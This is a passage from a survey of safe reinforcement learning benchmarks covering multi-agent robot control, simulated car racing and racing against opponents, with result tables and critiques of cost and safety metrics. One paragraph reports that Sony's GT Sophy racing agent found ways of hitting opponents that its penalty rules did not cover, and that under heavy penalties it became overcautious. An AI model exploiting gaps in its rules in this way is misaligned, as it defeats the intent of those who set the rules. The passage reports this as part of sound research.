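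Step 4 uses the real cost because the world model tends to underestimate it. The model did so in 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked. In the two settings with CA-MAMBA's standard multiplier rule, it underestimated cost by about a third.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA on three of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks: an Ant divided between two agents, an Ant divided among four, and a HalfCheetah divided between two. The cost limit was 25, so the robot could exceed the speed limit on up to 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. They trained CA-MAMBA for one million environment steps and the baselines for ten million, and also measured the baselines at one million. The results are means over three runs, or two for MACPO on HalfCheetah.

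| Task | Method | Return, 1M steps | Cost, 1M steps | Return, 10M steps | Cost, 10M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,836 | 17.4 | – | – |
| Ant, 4 agents | MACPO | 374 | 0.3 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 | 0.3 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,574 | 0.5 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
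| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 2,527 | 16.6 | – | – |

At one million steps, all three methods meet the cost limit, and CA-MAMBA earns between 2.8 and 12 times the return of the baselines. The baselines' lower costs do not make them safer in any useful sense. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute these near-zero costs to the robots not yet having learned to run, which meant they rarely reached the speed limit.

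The results at ten million steps support this explanation for MACPO. Its return on HalfCheetah rose from 207 to 1,374, and its cost rose from 0 to 22. MAPPO-Lagrangian's return on the four-agent Ant more than tripled, but its cost stayed close to zero. It had learned to run without speeding, so its low cost at ten million steps is much better evidence of safety than the same cost at one million.

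### Cost can rise and fall with the training budget

A longer budget does not steadily raise or lower cost. These are CA-MAMBA's results at intermediate points in the same runs:

| Steps | Ant (2 agents) return | Ant cost | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 836 | 0.0 | 1,136 | 30.1 |
| 500,000 | 1,086 | 6.8 | 2,000 | 5.4 |
| 700,000 | 1,614 | 53.1 | 2,588 | 22.3 |
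| 800,000 | 1,794 | 82.9 | 2,545 | 37.6 |
| 900,000 | 1,838 | 32.7 | 2,528 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,836 | 17.4 | 2,527 | 16.6 |

CA-MAMBA exceeded the cost limit on both tasks at 800,000 steps but met it on both at 500,000 and one million, so the conclusion depends on when training stops. HalfCheetah's return barely changed after 700,000 steps, while its cost moved between 3.9 and 37.6, so a flat return curve does not show that cost has settled.

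Part of this movement occurs because the multiplier responds late, which lets the Ant get faster for a long time before the penalty is large enough to counter it. Some of it is probably noise. Each figure uses only the last 5,000 steps, about five full-length episodes per run, and at 800,000 steps the standard deviation of the Ant's cost across the three runs was 72.

The number of training steps also affects which method looks best. On the four-agent Ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian has a higher return after ten million steps than CA-MAMBA has after one million. CA-MAMBA is still preferable if environment steps are hard to collect, but in a fast simulator they may not be. One million steps on HalfCheetah took CA-MAMBA about 4.5 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for MACPO and 0.7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. At those speeds, ten million steps would take roughly 11 hours for MACPO and 7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

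A method that learns from fewer steps can still violate constraints more during training. On the two-agent Ant, CA-MAMBA accumulated more cost above the limit over its first million steps than MACPO did.

### Results under tight limits

A limit of 25 is generous for these tasks, so Shmueli and Shperberg also tried limits of 0.2, 1 and 5. The table shows return followed by cost.

| Method | Steps | Ant, 2 agents (limit 0.2) | Ant, 4 agents (limit 1) | HalfCheetah (limit 5) |
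|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA, standard multiplier | 1M | 2,268 / 24.3 | 1,241 / 2.5 | 1,973 / 18.2 |
| CA-MAMBA, multiplier 10× faster | 1M | 1,618 / 4.1 | 1,559 / 4.2 | 1,481 / 4.6 |
| CA-MAMBA, PID multiplier | 1M | 1,289 / 0.9 | 1,417 / 2.4 | 2,271 / 5.2 |
| MACPO | 10M | 859 / 1.2 | 1,098 / 3.4 | 1,317 / 5.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10M | 1,549 / 0.13 | 1,723 / 0.43 | 1,138 / 0.10 |

After ten million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian meets all three limits, while MACPO meets only the HalfCheetah limit. MACPO had met all three at one million steps, but with returns of only 181 to 315, so its robots had probably not yet learned to run. CA-MAMBA meets only the HalfCheetah limit, and only with the faster multiplier. That result is unstable, since the same runs exceeded the limit at 800,000 and 900,000 steps.

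CA-MAMBA could be missing the limits because its world model predicts cost badly or because its multiplier, λ, is too low. Shmueli and Shperberg tested these explanations on HalfCheetah by fixing λ at 1, which weights variations in predicted cost and predicted reward equally. In two sets of three runs, all six runs finished under the cost limit of 5. The sets had mean costs of 0.6 and 2.4, with about the same return as the standard version. With λ fixed at 0, the cost was above 400. The model's cost predictions were therefore good enough to train a safe policy, and the multiplier was the main problem.

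It was so slow because of the settings. After each episode, the standard rule raises λ by 0.00004 times the excess cost. If the excess stayed at 20, λ would take 1,250 episodes to reach 1, but one million steps contain only 1,000 episodes. Starting λ at 1 and letting it adjust reduced the mean cost to 4.0, although one of the three runs still finished above the limit.

A weight of 1 may not suit every task. The experiment covers a single velocity task, and none of the three adjustable rules in the table met either of the tight Ant limits. In a separate test on StarCraft battles, where the cost counts lost units, CA-MAMBA had a lower mean cost than both baselines in 23 of 24 settings after 100,000 steps, but it met only 5 of the 12 non-zero limits and none of the zero limits.

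During training, CA-MAMBA's agents send each other messages about their previous actions and their estimates of the current situation. When they had to act without messages on HalfCheetah, their mean return at a cost limit of 25 fell from 2,527 to 982 and their cost rose to 64, although the results varied greatly between runs. Acting without messages caused no consistent loss on the Ant tasks. Agents that move the same pair of legs may depend on each other more than most separate robots would.

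### Robots that must avoid each other

Separate robots face a different problem because each one senses only what is nearby, its neighbours keep changing, and another robot's actions can make a safe move unsafe. A group at MIT and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed two methods for this setting, both of which aim for no violations rather than a low average.

The earlier method is DGPPO, from Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. It learns a control barrier function together with the policy. The function assigns each robot a number B, which is 0 or less when the robot is safe, and limits how quickly B may rise:

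B_next ≤ (1 − a) × B_now

In the main experiments a is 0.3, so a robot at −1 can move to −0.7, then −0.49, then −0.343. It can approach danger but must slow down as it gets closer, and it never crosses 0. With a = 0 the robot could not approach at all, and with a = 1.2 it could jump from −1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues tried both values and, as the formula predicts, got an overcautious policy with a = 0 and an unsafe one with a = 1.2. The choice among values in between made little difference.

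B estimates the worst violation a robot will experience if the team continues with its current policy. A neural network calculates B from a graph of the robots and obstacles within sensing range. The network can learn to ignore neighbours near the edge of that range, so B need not jump when one appears or disappears. The network also works for teams of any size.

During training, the policy learns to do the task better from steps that satisfy the inequality, but learns only to reduce the violation from steps that break it. DGPPO has no safety filter to correct actions after training, so safety depends on how well the policy has learned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the inequality to hold in every state and that this is hard to achieve in practice. The method also needs twice as many simulated steps per update, because it estimates B from extra episodes without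 exploration noise.

Def-MARL, from Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, takes another approach. Both papers use "cost" for the negative of the reward, which is called task cost here to keep it apart from safety cost. Def-MARL gives the team a task-cost budget z and trains the policy to minimise the larger of two numbers:

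max(worst violation, task cost − z)

The epigraph form trains a policy to reduce the larger of two numbers, the worst constraint violation and the task cost minus a budget z. Suppose the worst violation is 0.2 and the task cost is 10. If z is 12, the numbers are 0.2 and −2, so training reduces the violation. If z is 5, they are 0.2 and 5, so training reduces the task cost. The best safe policy corresponds to the smallest z for which both numbers can be 0 or less.

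Def-MARL trains more stably than methods that use a Lagrange multiplier. When the limit on violations is zero, the multiplier keeps growing and scales up the safety part of every update, so updates can become very large. Def-MARL instead uses a budget z, which is only subtracted and so doesn't enlarge the updates. It trains one policy for many values of z, and after training each robot chooses the smallest z that it predicts will keep it safe. In theory, connected robots should then agree to use the largest z that any of them chose, but skipping this communication step made little difference in tests with three robots.

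### Safety rate against task cost

Both papers plot task cost against the safety rate, the share of robots that stay safe for a whole episode. They use three seeds and 32 starting positions per trained policy. DGPPO's tests cover seven tasks in three simulators, mostly with three robots, though one task was also run with five and seven. Def-MARL's tests cover eight tasks, six with separate robots and two that divide up HalfCheetah bodies. Its training teams ranged from 3 robots to 16, where GPU memory ran out.

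The baselines were MAPPO-Lagrangian and InforMARL, a multi-agent method that ignores safety constraints, so a penalty for violations was added to its objective. Both were sensitive to their settings. In the Def-MARL experiments, a penalty weight of 0.02 usually gave a low task cost but frequent violations, while a weight of 0.5 kept the robots safe but made them do the task badly. The best compromise differed from task to task. When three robots had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, the team left one robot behind under the lightest penalty and ignored the goals under the heaviest. DGPPO and Def-MARL each used one group of settings for all tasks and achieved safety rates near 100% with a low task cost.

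Zhang and colleagues found that MAPPO-Lagrangian's official code changes the multiplier at a rate of only 0.0000001, so the multiplier stays close to its starting value and the method behaves almost like a fixed penalty. They therefore tested two starting values, 1 and 5, which led to the same trade-off as light and heavy penalties. They also tested a version with a much faster rate, which did adapt, but its training was unstable and it performed worst of all on the three-robot tasks. Because the limit was zero, these results don't show how MAPPO-Lagrangian would compare under a small positive limit.

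Def-MARL isn't free of trade-offs either. It has a safety margin ξ, which makes each robot choose a more cautious budget. On a task in which three robots form a line, the margin had this effect:

| Margin ξ | Safety rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |

Raising the margin from zero to the largest value tested removes every observed violation and increases the task cost by about 25%. The main experiments all use a margin of 0.4. The margin seems easier to choose than a penalty weight because moderate changes to it have moderate effects, but someone still has to decide how much task performance to give up.

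Zhang and colleagues also tested Def-MARL on small drones. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, and they succeeded from all 16 starting positions. A planner that controlled each drone separately succeeded in 62.5% of attempts. A planner that controlled all three together never succeeded, because it left drones on the wrong side of the corridor. Sixteen successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 83%, and the drone tests did not include any of the other learning methods. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses DGPPO to train drones in simulation to carry a load together, then transfers the policy to real drones.

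### What averages over a team leave out

If four delivery robots finish an episode with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 80, their mean cost is 20. The team passes a limit of 25, although one robot's cost is more than three times that limit. Adding safe robots makes the violation harder to detect because it lowers the mean. A team of two with costs of 0 and 80 would average 40 and fail.

CA-MAMBA constrains the mean of the agents' costs. This does no harm on the velocity tasks, where all the agents receive the same cost, but on tasks with separate robots, the mean could stay within the limit while one robot exceeds it. Setting a limit for each robot, as in Gu and colleagues' constrained Markov game, would catch this, as would reporting the highest cost in the team alongside the mean.

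The safety rate has a related weakness, because it counts robots instead of episodes. If each of 32 robots has an independent 99% chance of staying safe, the chance that all 32 stay safe is 0.99³², or about 72.5%. More than a quarter of episodes would then contain a violation, even with a safety rate of 99%.

Teams with similar per-robot safety rates can differ greatly in how often every robot stays safe. In Def-MARL's largest tests, Zhang and colleagues took a policy trained with eight robots and ran it on larger teams at the same density. The per-robot safety rate was 99.8% with 32 robots and 99.5% with 512. If violations were independent, all the robots would be safe in about 94% of episodes with 32 robots, but in only about 8% with 512.

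Violations are unlikely to be independent, since a collision between two robots makes both unsafe. If every violation in the 512-robot test came from a separate collision between two robots, about 28% of episodes would have no violations. The safety rate alone allows an even wider range. With 32 robots and a safety rate of 99%, anywhere from 68% to 99% of episodes could be fully safe, depending on whether the violations are spread out or concentrated in a few episodes.

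The appropriate measure depends on the consequences of a safety violation. The share of safe robots is useful to a warehouse operator who pays for each damaged robot. If any collision stops the whole warehouse, the operator needs to know the share of episodes in which every robot stayed safe. Zhang and colleagues used this stricter standard in the drone corridor, where an attempt succeeded only if the team covered all the goals and every drone stayed safe throughout.

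## Comparisons on simulated single-car racing

Researchers who test a single car must decide what counts as unsafe, but not which agent is responsible for a collision. A violation could mean leaving the track, hitting an obstacle or losing grip, and each definition favours a different way of driving. Most of the studies below date from 2021 and 2022, so their rankings cover older algorithms, but researchers still face the same problems in defining violations.

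### One racing game, three kinds of cost

Three of the tasks adapt the same simple game from Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments. A car drives around a randomly generated track and earns reward for each new tile of track it touches. The policy receives a view of the track from above as input.

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, made two versions of the game. In both, finishing a track is worth 1,000 points, spread evenly over its tiles, and an episode ends when the car has visited every tile or after 1,000 steps. The two versions penalize the car for different things. A third version comes from Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

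| Task | What costs 1 per step | What costs nothing | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRacing | Driving outside the track | Skidding | 0.0005 per step |
| SafeRacingObstacle | Hitting an obstacle on the track | Leaving the track | 0.0005 per step |
| Car-Racing with a skid cost | Skidding with any wheel | Leaving the track | 0 per episode |

A limit of 0.0005 allows one unsafe step in 2,000, or half a step per full-length episode on average. Safety Gym's usual limit is 50 times higher.

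The choice of cost changed how the car drove. In SafeRacingObstacle, Yu and colleagues found that their trained car left the track at most sharp bends, giving up the reward for the tiles it skipped. They explain that the car is unstable when it turns sharply at speed, and that dodging obstacles there takes more precise control than the policy had learned. Leaving the track avoids cost in SafeRacingObstacle, but in SafeRacing one step off the track per episode would be twice the permitted average.

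### The safety editor's results

Yu and colleagues used the two tasks to test SEditor, which has two networks. The first proposes the action that should earn the most reward, ignoring cost. The second, the safety editor, adds a correction, which can be large enough to replace the proposal entirely. The editor learns to lower the predicted future cost while giving up as little predicted future reward as possible. It resembles a safety filter, but it learns which actions are unsafe from experience and needs no model of the car.

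They compared SEditor with four other methods, using nine seeds each:

- SAC, which ignores cost;
- SAC-actor2x-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC and doubles the size of its policy network to match SEditor's two networks;
- PPO-Lagrangian;
- FOCOPS, a constrained relative of PPO that also penalises large changes to the policy.

They left out CPO because its calculations are impractical for the large networks that process images. Their main measure combines return and violations in one number:

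safety-weighted utility = min(1, target rate ÷ actual violation rate) × (return ÷ SAC's return)

A method that stays within the violation limit is scored on return alone, and one with twice the permitted violations loses half its score. A high return can therefore make up for exceeding the limit, which a feasible-first ranking would not allow. For example, a policy with twice the permitted violations and twice SAC's return would score 1.

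| Method | SafeRacing | SafeRacingObstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| FOCOPS | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| SAC-actor2x-Lag | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| SEditor | 1.28 | 0.57 |

SEditor was the only method to meet the target by the end of training, so its scores are its return relative to SAC's. Its return was about 28% higher than SAC's on SafeRacing and 43% lower on SafeRacingObstacle. The constrained baselines' scores are harder to interpret. For example, SAC-actor2x-Lag's 0.37 could mean a return equal to SAC's with nearly three times the permitted violations, or a lower return with fewer violations.

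SEditor, a constrained method, earned more reward than the unconstrained SAC, which is odd because SAC was free to drive in exactly the same way. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the off-track cost, which guides a car that would otherwise easily get lost on the map and waste many steps. The reward gives no signal once the car has strayed from the tiles, whereas the cost applies at every off-track step. Because the constraint supplied information that SAC's reward lacked, SEditor's higher return does not show that safe driving is faster in general.

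SAC's score fits this explanation poorly. Its return ratio is 1 by definition, so a score of 0.14 implies a violation rate about seven times the target, or three to four off-track steps in a full episode, which is very few for a car that is lost. If the published score is an average of per-run scores, a few clean runs could have raised it and hidden others with many more violations.

On SafeRacingObstacle, SAC's score implies that it collided at roughly 30 times the permitted rate. SEditor met the target but earned a much lower return, partly because it skipped corners.

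Yu and colleagues also tested a version of the editor that penalizes any large change to the action, as earlier safety layers did. The standard version penalizes a correction only if it lowers predicted reward. The two did about equally well on Safety Gym, but the alternative hardly learned on SafeRacingObstacle. A race car can often make a large swerve round an obstacle without losing reward, but near the edge of the track, a slight change in steering can make it miss the next tile.

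SEditor may lead partly because it learns faster. Yu and colleagues expected PPO-Lagrangian to need many more samples than the methods built on SAC, which reuse old experience. On the 12 Safety Gym tasks, SEditor's average score was about 51% higher than SAC-actor2x-Lag's in the main experiments, but only 17% higher when both were trained for ten million steps. The longer test did not include the racing tasks.

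### A cost limit of zero

Ma and colleagues wanted a car that would violate its constraint rarely even while learning. Their method, CAP (Conservative and Adaptive Penalty), learns a world model from images of the track and uses it to plan. The model is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so CAP adds a penalty to every predicted cost:

cautious cost = predicted cost + κ × the model's uncertainty

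To choose an action, the planner simulates 1,000 sequences of 12 actions. It discards those whose cautious cost exceeds the limit, keeps the 100 with the highest reward, and samples new sequences similar to them. After ten rounds, it has a plan. If fewer than 100 sequences meet the limit, the planner keeps the 100 with the lowest cost, regardless of reward.

CAP adjusts κ after each episode, raising it when the real cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. On the racing task, where the limit is 0, κ can never fall, and neither can a Lagrange multiplier under the same limit.

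The results below give return and cost averaged over the last ten episodes, followed by the number of training episodes with a violation. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Method | Steps | Return | Cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200,000 | 48.8 | 224.8 | 196 |
| PPO | 1 million | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 |
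| FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |
| CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

CAP nearly matched FOCOPS's final return with a fifth of the steps and far fewer violations during training. It still skidded in almost half of its 200 training episodes, and its final cost of 0.4 was above the limit. Under a strict feasible-first ranking, PPO-Lagrangian would rank first after a million steps, because it alone reached a cost of 0. But it did so by standing still, and its return was lower than the 3.9 a random policy earned.

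PPO's cost fell by three quarters between the two measurements, even though its training did not penalise skidding. A falling cost is therefore weak evidence that a constraint is working, unless the study also trains the same method without the constraint.

Exploration inevitably causes some skids at first, so Ma and colleagues also look at the slope of the cumulative violation curve. This curve plots the number of violating episodes so far against training time, and it flattens as the car learns to avoid skids. Of two methods with 90 violations each, one might have all of them in its first 100 episodes, while the other keeps skidding at a steady rate. FOCOPS's slope was 0.86 violations per episode over its first 200 episodes and about 0.51 over the next 800.

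PPO-Lagrangian's slope over those last 800 episodes was exactly 0, again because the car was parked. Ma and colleagues avoid this trap by comparing slopes only among versions of CAP that learned to drive. These are the versions they tested, all after 200,000 steps:

| κ | Return | Cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
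| Fixed at 1 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| Fixed at 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

A penalty of κ = 10 stopped the car from learning to drive. The planner's rules suggest that this happened because a large κ puts almost every unfamiliar sequence over the limit, so the planner selects for low cost and ignores reward. The car would then rarely gather the experience that would make the model more certain. The adaptive version reached the same final cost as the two heaviest penalties with a much higher return, but had more violations during training than either.

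### When leaving the track ends the episode

*Learn-to-Race*, a 2021 environment by Herman, Francis and colleagues, simulates full-size racing cars on models of real circuits. Policies are trained on Thruxton (3.8 km per lap) and Anglesey in Britain and tested on a road course in Las Vegas. The policy sets steering and acceleration using images from a front-facing camera, either alone or with readings such as speed, position and brake pressure. By default, the reward increases with progress and includes a penalty for going out of bounds, and there is no separate cost signal.

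An episode is three laps from a standing start. It ends early if at least two wheels leave the drivable area or the car makes too little progress. The two main metrics are average speed and episode completion percentage, the share of the three laps that the car covered. Herman and colleagues tested human experts, a SAC policy that used only camera images as input, and model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the car.

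| Driver | Track | Completion | Duration | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Thruxton | 100% | 236 s | 171 km/h |
| MPC | Thruxton | 100% | 904 s | 45 km/h |
| SAC | Thruxton | 31.1% | 251 s | 51 km/h |
| Human experts | Las Vegas | 100% | 176 s | 114 km/h |
| MPC | Las Vegas | 69.5% | 353 s | 41 km/h |
| SAC | Las Vegas | 11.8% | 110 s | 22 km/h |

Completion mixes safety with performance because a car can fail to finish for opposite reasons. At Thruxton, SAC covered about nine tenths of the first lap but could not get through a difficult section near the finish line. In Las Vegas, it learned to stop a third of the way round to avoid going out of bounds. The completion figures alone, 31.1% and 11.8%, do not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

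Early termination also implicitly penalizes leaving the track, because the car loses all the reward it could still have earned. For the same violation, a car that goes off after 10% of an episode forfeits 90% of the progress reward, while one that goes off after 95% forfeits only 5%. Because the episode stops at once, the record also doesn't show whether the car would have recovered in a second or hit a barrier.

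Average speed has a similar weakness. SAC averaged a higher speed than MPC at Thruxton, although MPC finished all three laps and SAC never finished one. MPC's speed also reflects the cautious 45 km/h target that Herman and colleagues set for it.

Trajectory admissibility is closer to a cost. It is 1 − √(t_u/t_e), where t_u is the time spent with exactly one wheel outside the drivable area and t_e is the length of the episode. The square root magnifies small lapses. Human experts, who cut corners at more than three times SAC's speed, scored 0.93 at Thruxton, which means they had one wheel outside for about 0.5% of the time. SAC scored 0.97, or about 0.1%.

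In *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced completion with a success rate for a public competition on the same environment. They had found that completion varied too much from run to run, because a car that made one mistake early in a long lap got no credit for the rest of it. The new metric divides the lap into segments. A car that fails in one segment restarts from a standstill at the start of the next one, and the success rate is the share of segments it completes. If a lap has ten segments and the car runs off once, halfway through the second, its completion is 15% but its success rate is 90%.

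Failures still include getting stuck, leaving the track and hitting something, so the success rate doesn't distinguish a car that stops from one that crashes. But the challenge ranked entries by success rate first and used speed only to break ties, which separates success from speed better than completion does. At Thruxton, 12 single-camera entries had a perfect success rate and no infractions, at average speeds from 36 to 152 km/h.

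Good results on a familiar track did not always carry over to Las Vegas, where each car had an hour to practise before its second-stage test. Infractions during practice also counted. One team that had lapped Thruxton cleanly at 116 km/h completed no segments in Las Vegas. Francis and colleagues report that the top teams used separate perception and control modules, with hand-written rules or MPC, rather than end-to-end reinforcement learning. The leaderboard therefore compares whole racing systems more than safe-learning algorithms. The SAGE experiment later used Learn-to-Race to test a safety filter.

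### A car that pays for losing stability

In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) penalize the car for unstable handling. They set limits on its yaw rate, which is how fast it rotates about its vertical axis, and its sideslip, which is the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves. They describe their work as the first to use reinforcement learning for a racing car's own stability, although the 2021 skid cost had a similar aim in a much simpler simulator.

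The yaw-rate limit is μg/u, where μ is the road's friction coefficient, g is gravity and u is forward speed. With μ = 1, the car may rotate at about 28 degrees per second at 20 m/s but only 14 at 40 m/s. Like the barrier rule in DGPPO, the cost penalizes the car for approaching a limit too fast. Leaving the track lowers the reward but does not add to these costs.

The method, TraD-RL, builds on SAC and has three parts:

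1. Before training, a program calculates the racing line with the least curvature and a suitable speed at each point. The policy sees this line and earns reward for following it.
2. Two Lagrange multipliers penalise the yaw-rate and sideslip costs.
3. For the first 200,000 steps, the car aims for the calculated speeds. For the last 50,000, its target is the highest speed it can physically reach.

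Leng and colleagues trained on a model of Berlin's Formula E circuit, with five seeds, and tested there and at Modena in Italy. PPO, DDPG (an older algorithm related to SAC) and TAL (which learns using a racing line) do not account for the stability costs, while SAC-Lagrangian penalises them. The last two rows each show TraD-RL with one part removed. The violation columns give the number of times the car crossed each stability limit in a lap, divided by the lap time.

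| Method | Berlin lap (s) | Yaw | Sideslip | Modena lap (s) | Yaw | Sideslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 64.2 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 56.4 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| DDPG | 63.6 | 18.7 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 19.4 | 9.5 |
| PPO | 77.5 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 53.7 | 17.1 | 4.6 |
| TAL | 62.4 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 46.5 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 104.6 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 50.1 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| TraD-RL | 53.9 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 45.5 | 17.1 | 5.7 |
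| TraD-RL without constraints | 46.1 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 41.1 | 19.2 | 10.6 |
| TraD-RL without racing line | 115.3 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 73.8 | 16.5 | 7.1 |

Among the six complete methods, TraD-RL had the fastest average lap on both tracks. At Modena its lead over TAL was only one second, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.8 seconds, so that result is uncertain. TraD-RL had more violations of both kinds than MPC and SAC-Lagrangian on both tracks.

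Speed explains much of this pattern, because a slow car will usually look stable on these measures however it was trained. SAC-Lagrangian's average speed rose from 23 m/s in Berlin to 41 m/s at Modena, and its yaw violations more than doubled. When Leng and colleagues added noise to TraD-RL's observations in Berlin, the car slowed down and its sideslip violations fell, which they attribute to more cautious driving.

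The best evidence about the constraints comes from removing them from TraD-RL, since the rest of the system stays the same. The constraints made the car more stable but slower. They cut the rate of sideslip violations by about half on both tracks and made laps 17% slower in Berlin and 11% slower at Modena. Leng and colleagues argue that the constraints do not simply trade speed for safety. TraD-RL is both faster and more stable than DDPG and TAL, but its racing line and two-stage training could explain the speed.

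Dividing by lap time also makes the yaw result look better than it is. In Berlin, the constraints lowered yaw violations per unit of time by about 10%, but each lap took longer. Multiplying the average rate by the average lap time gives about 6% more yaw violations per lap than without the constraints. Sideslip violations fell by about 40% per lap, so they improved on both measures.

The table can't show whether TraD-RL met its cost limits, because it counts crossings, while the limits apply to the rate of approach. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces unstable moments but that they can still occur at any step. They also used a simplified tyre model that does not capture how tyres lose grip at the handling limit, where a racing car's stability matters most.

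*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses a simpler measure of violations, counting laps without a collision separately from lap time, though it trains the policy by imitation learning, in which the policy copies an expert. The expert drives close to the car's limits, so a small copying error in a fast, tight turn can put the car into the track boundary. To reduce this risk, the paper adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the learning objective. With the penalty, lap times were similar on average and varied less, and the policy needed far fewer rounds of training to avoid the boundary consistently.

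### Why results from different tracks cannot be pooled

Suppose a car cuts a corner and spends 20 steps entirely on the grass. It hits nothing, doesn't skid and remains stable. The same manoeuvre would have a different result in each study:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeRacing | Cost of 20 |
| SafeRacingObstacle | No cost |
| Car-Racing with a skid cost | No cost |
| Learn-to-Race | The episode ends |
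| TraD-RL | Lower reward, no cost |

An average over these costs would be meaningless. The violation measures also have different denominators: steps for SEditor, training episodes for CAP, lap segments for the Learn-to-Race Challenge and lap time for TraD-RL. Converting them to one unit would not help, because they would still count different events.

Performance is just as hard to combine. The same human experts in the same simulator averaged 171 km/h at Thruxton and 114 km/h in Las Vegas, so the track alone can change speed by a third. Yu and colleagues divide each return by that of an unconstrained method, but this works only if the unconstrained method drives well, and theirs apparently got lost. Other single-car tasks, such as Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne, use still other definitions of reward and cost.

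A comparison within one study can still show which of the tested methods did better under that study's constraint and training budget. The most informative comparisons change a single part, as Ma and colleagues did with κ and Leng and colleagues did with the stability constraints, because they show what that part contributed on that task. None of these cars had an opponent, so the comparisons don't test safe overtaking.

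Researchers could make results easier to compare by logging every kind of unsafe event, including those not penalized in training. For example, if the SafeRacingObstacle results also listed off-track steps, readers could see how many collisions the car avoided by driving onto the grass to get round obstacles.

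## Races against opponents in simulation and on real vehicles

In a race, a policy's safety record depends partly on its opponents because a collision depends on how both cars drive, whereas a car alone on a track can crash only through its own driving. A policy can also avoid collisions by following the car ahead and never trying to pass.

### Who is to blame for contact

In human racing, judges called stewards decide who was at fault. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that fault was a problem in developing GT Sophy, an agent that raced expert players in the video game Gran Turismo Sport, because the game reported contact between cars but not whether anyone deserved a penalty. In their example, a human brakes slightly early for a corner, and the agent behind may be unable to avoid a collision. The agent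 would get the penalty even though the human's mistake started the incident.

The developers first penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent became too cautious, braking around opponents and giving way to them. With very large penalties, it pulled over, let the other cars pass and then drove on alone, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). The developers then wrote rules that penalised only the collisions the agent caused, but it found ways of hitting opponents that the rules did not cover. The final version had a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for clear offences such as rear-ending another car.

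*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) turns two rules of human racing into formulas. A leading car counts as blocking when it overlaps laterally with the car behind. Under the one-motion rule, the leader is at fault if it starts blocking twice in a given period. Under the enough-space rule, it is at fault if it blocks a clearly faster car that was passing close to the edge of the track. These rules are easy to check from logged positions and speeds, but they can put the wrong driver at fault. For example, if the leader drives straight while the car behind swings out and tucks back in twice, the leader is still at fault under the one-motion formula.

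*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that its agent beat most of a human champion's results on the Sarthe circuit but spent more time in contact with other cars. Contact time does not distinguish the car that causes a collision from the car it hits.

Measuring only contact can also miss dangerous maneuvers. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) describes a physical race in which one drone defended a narrow lead by taking a wide line into a gate, forcing the drone behind into the gate's frame. A log of only what each drone hit would list a gate collision without showing that the leader caused it.

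### End2Race

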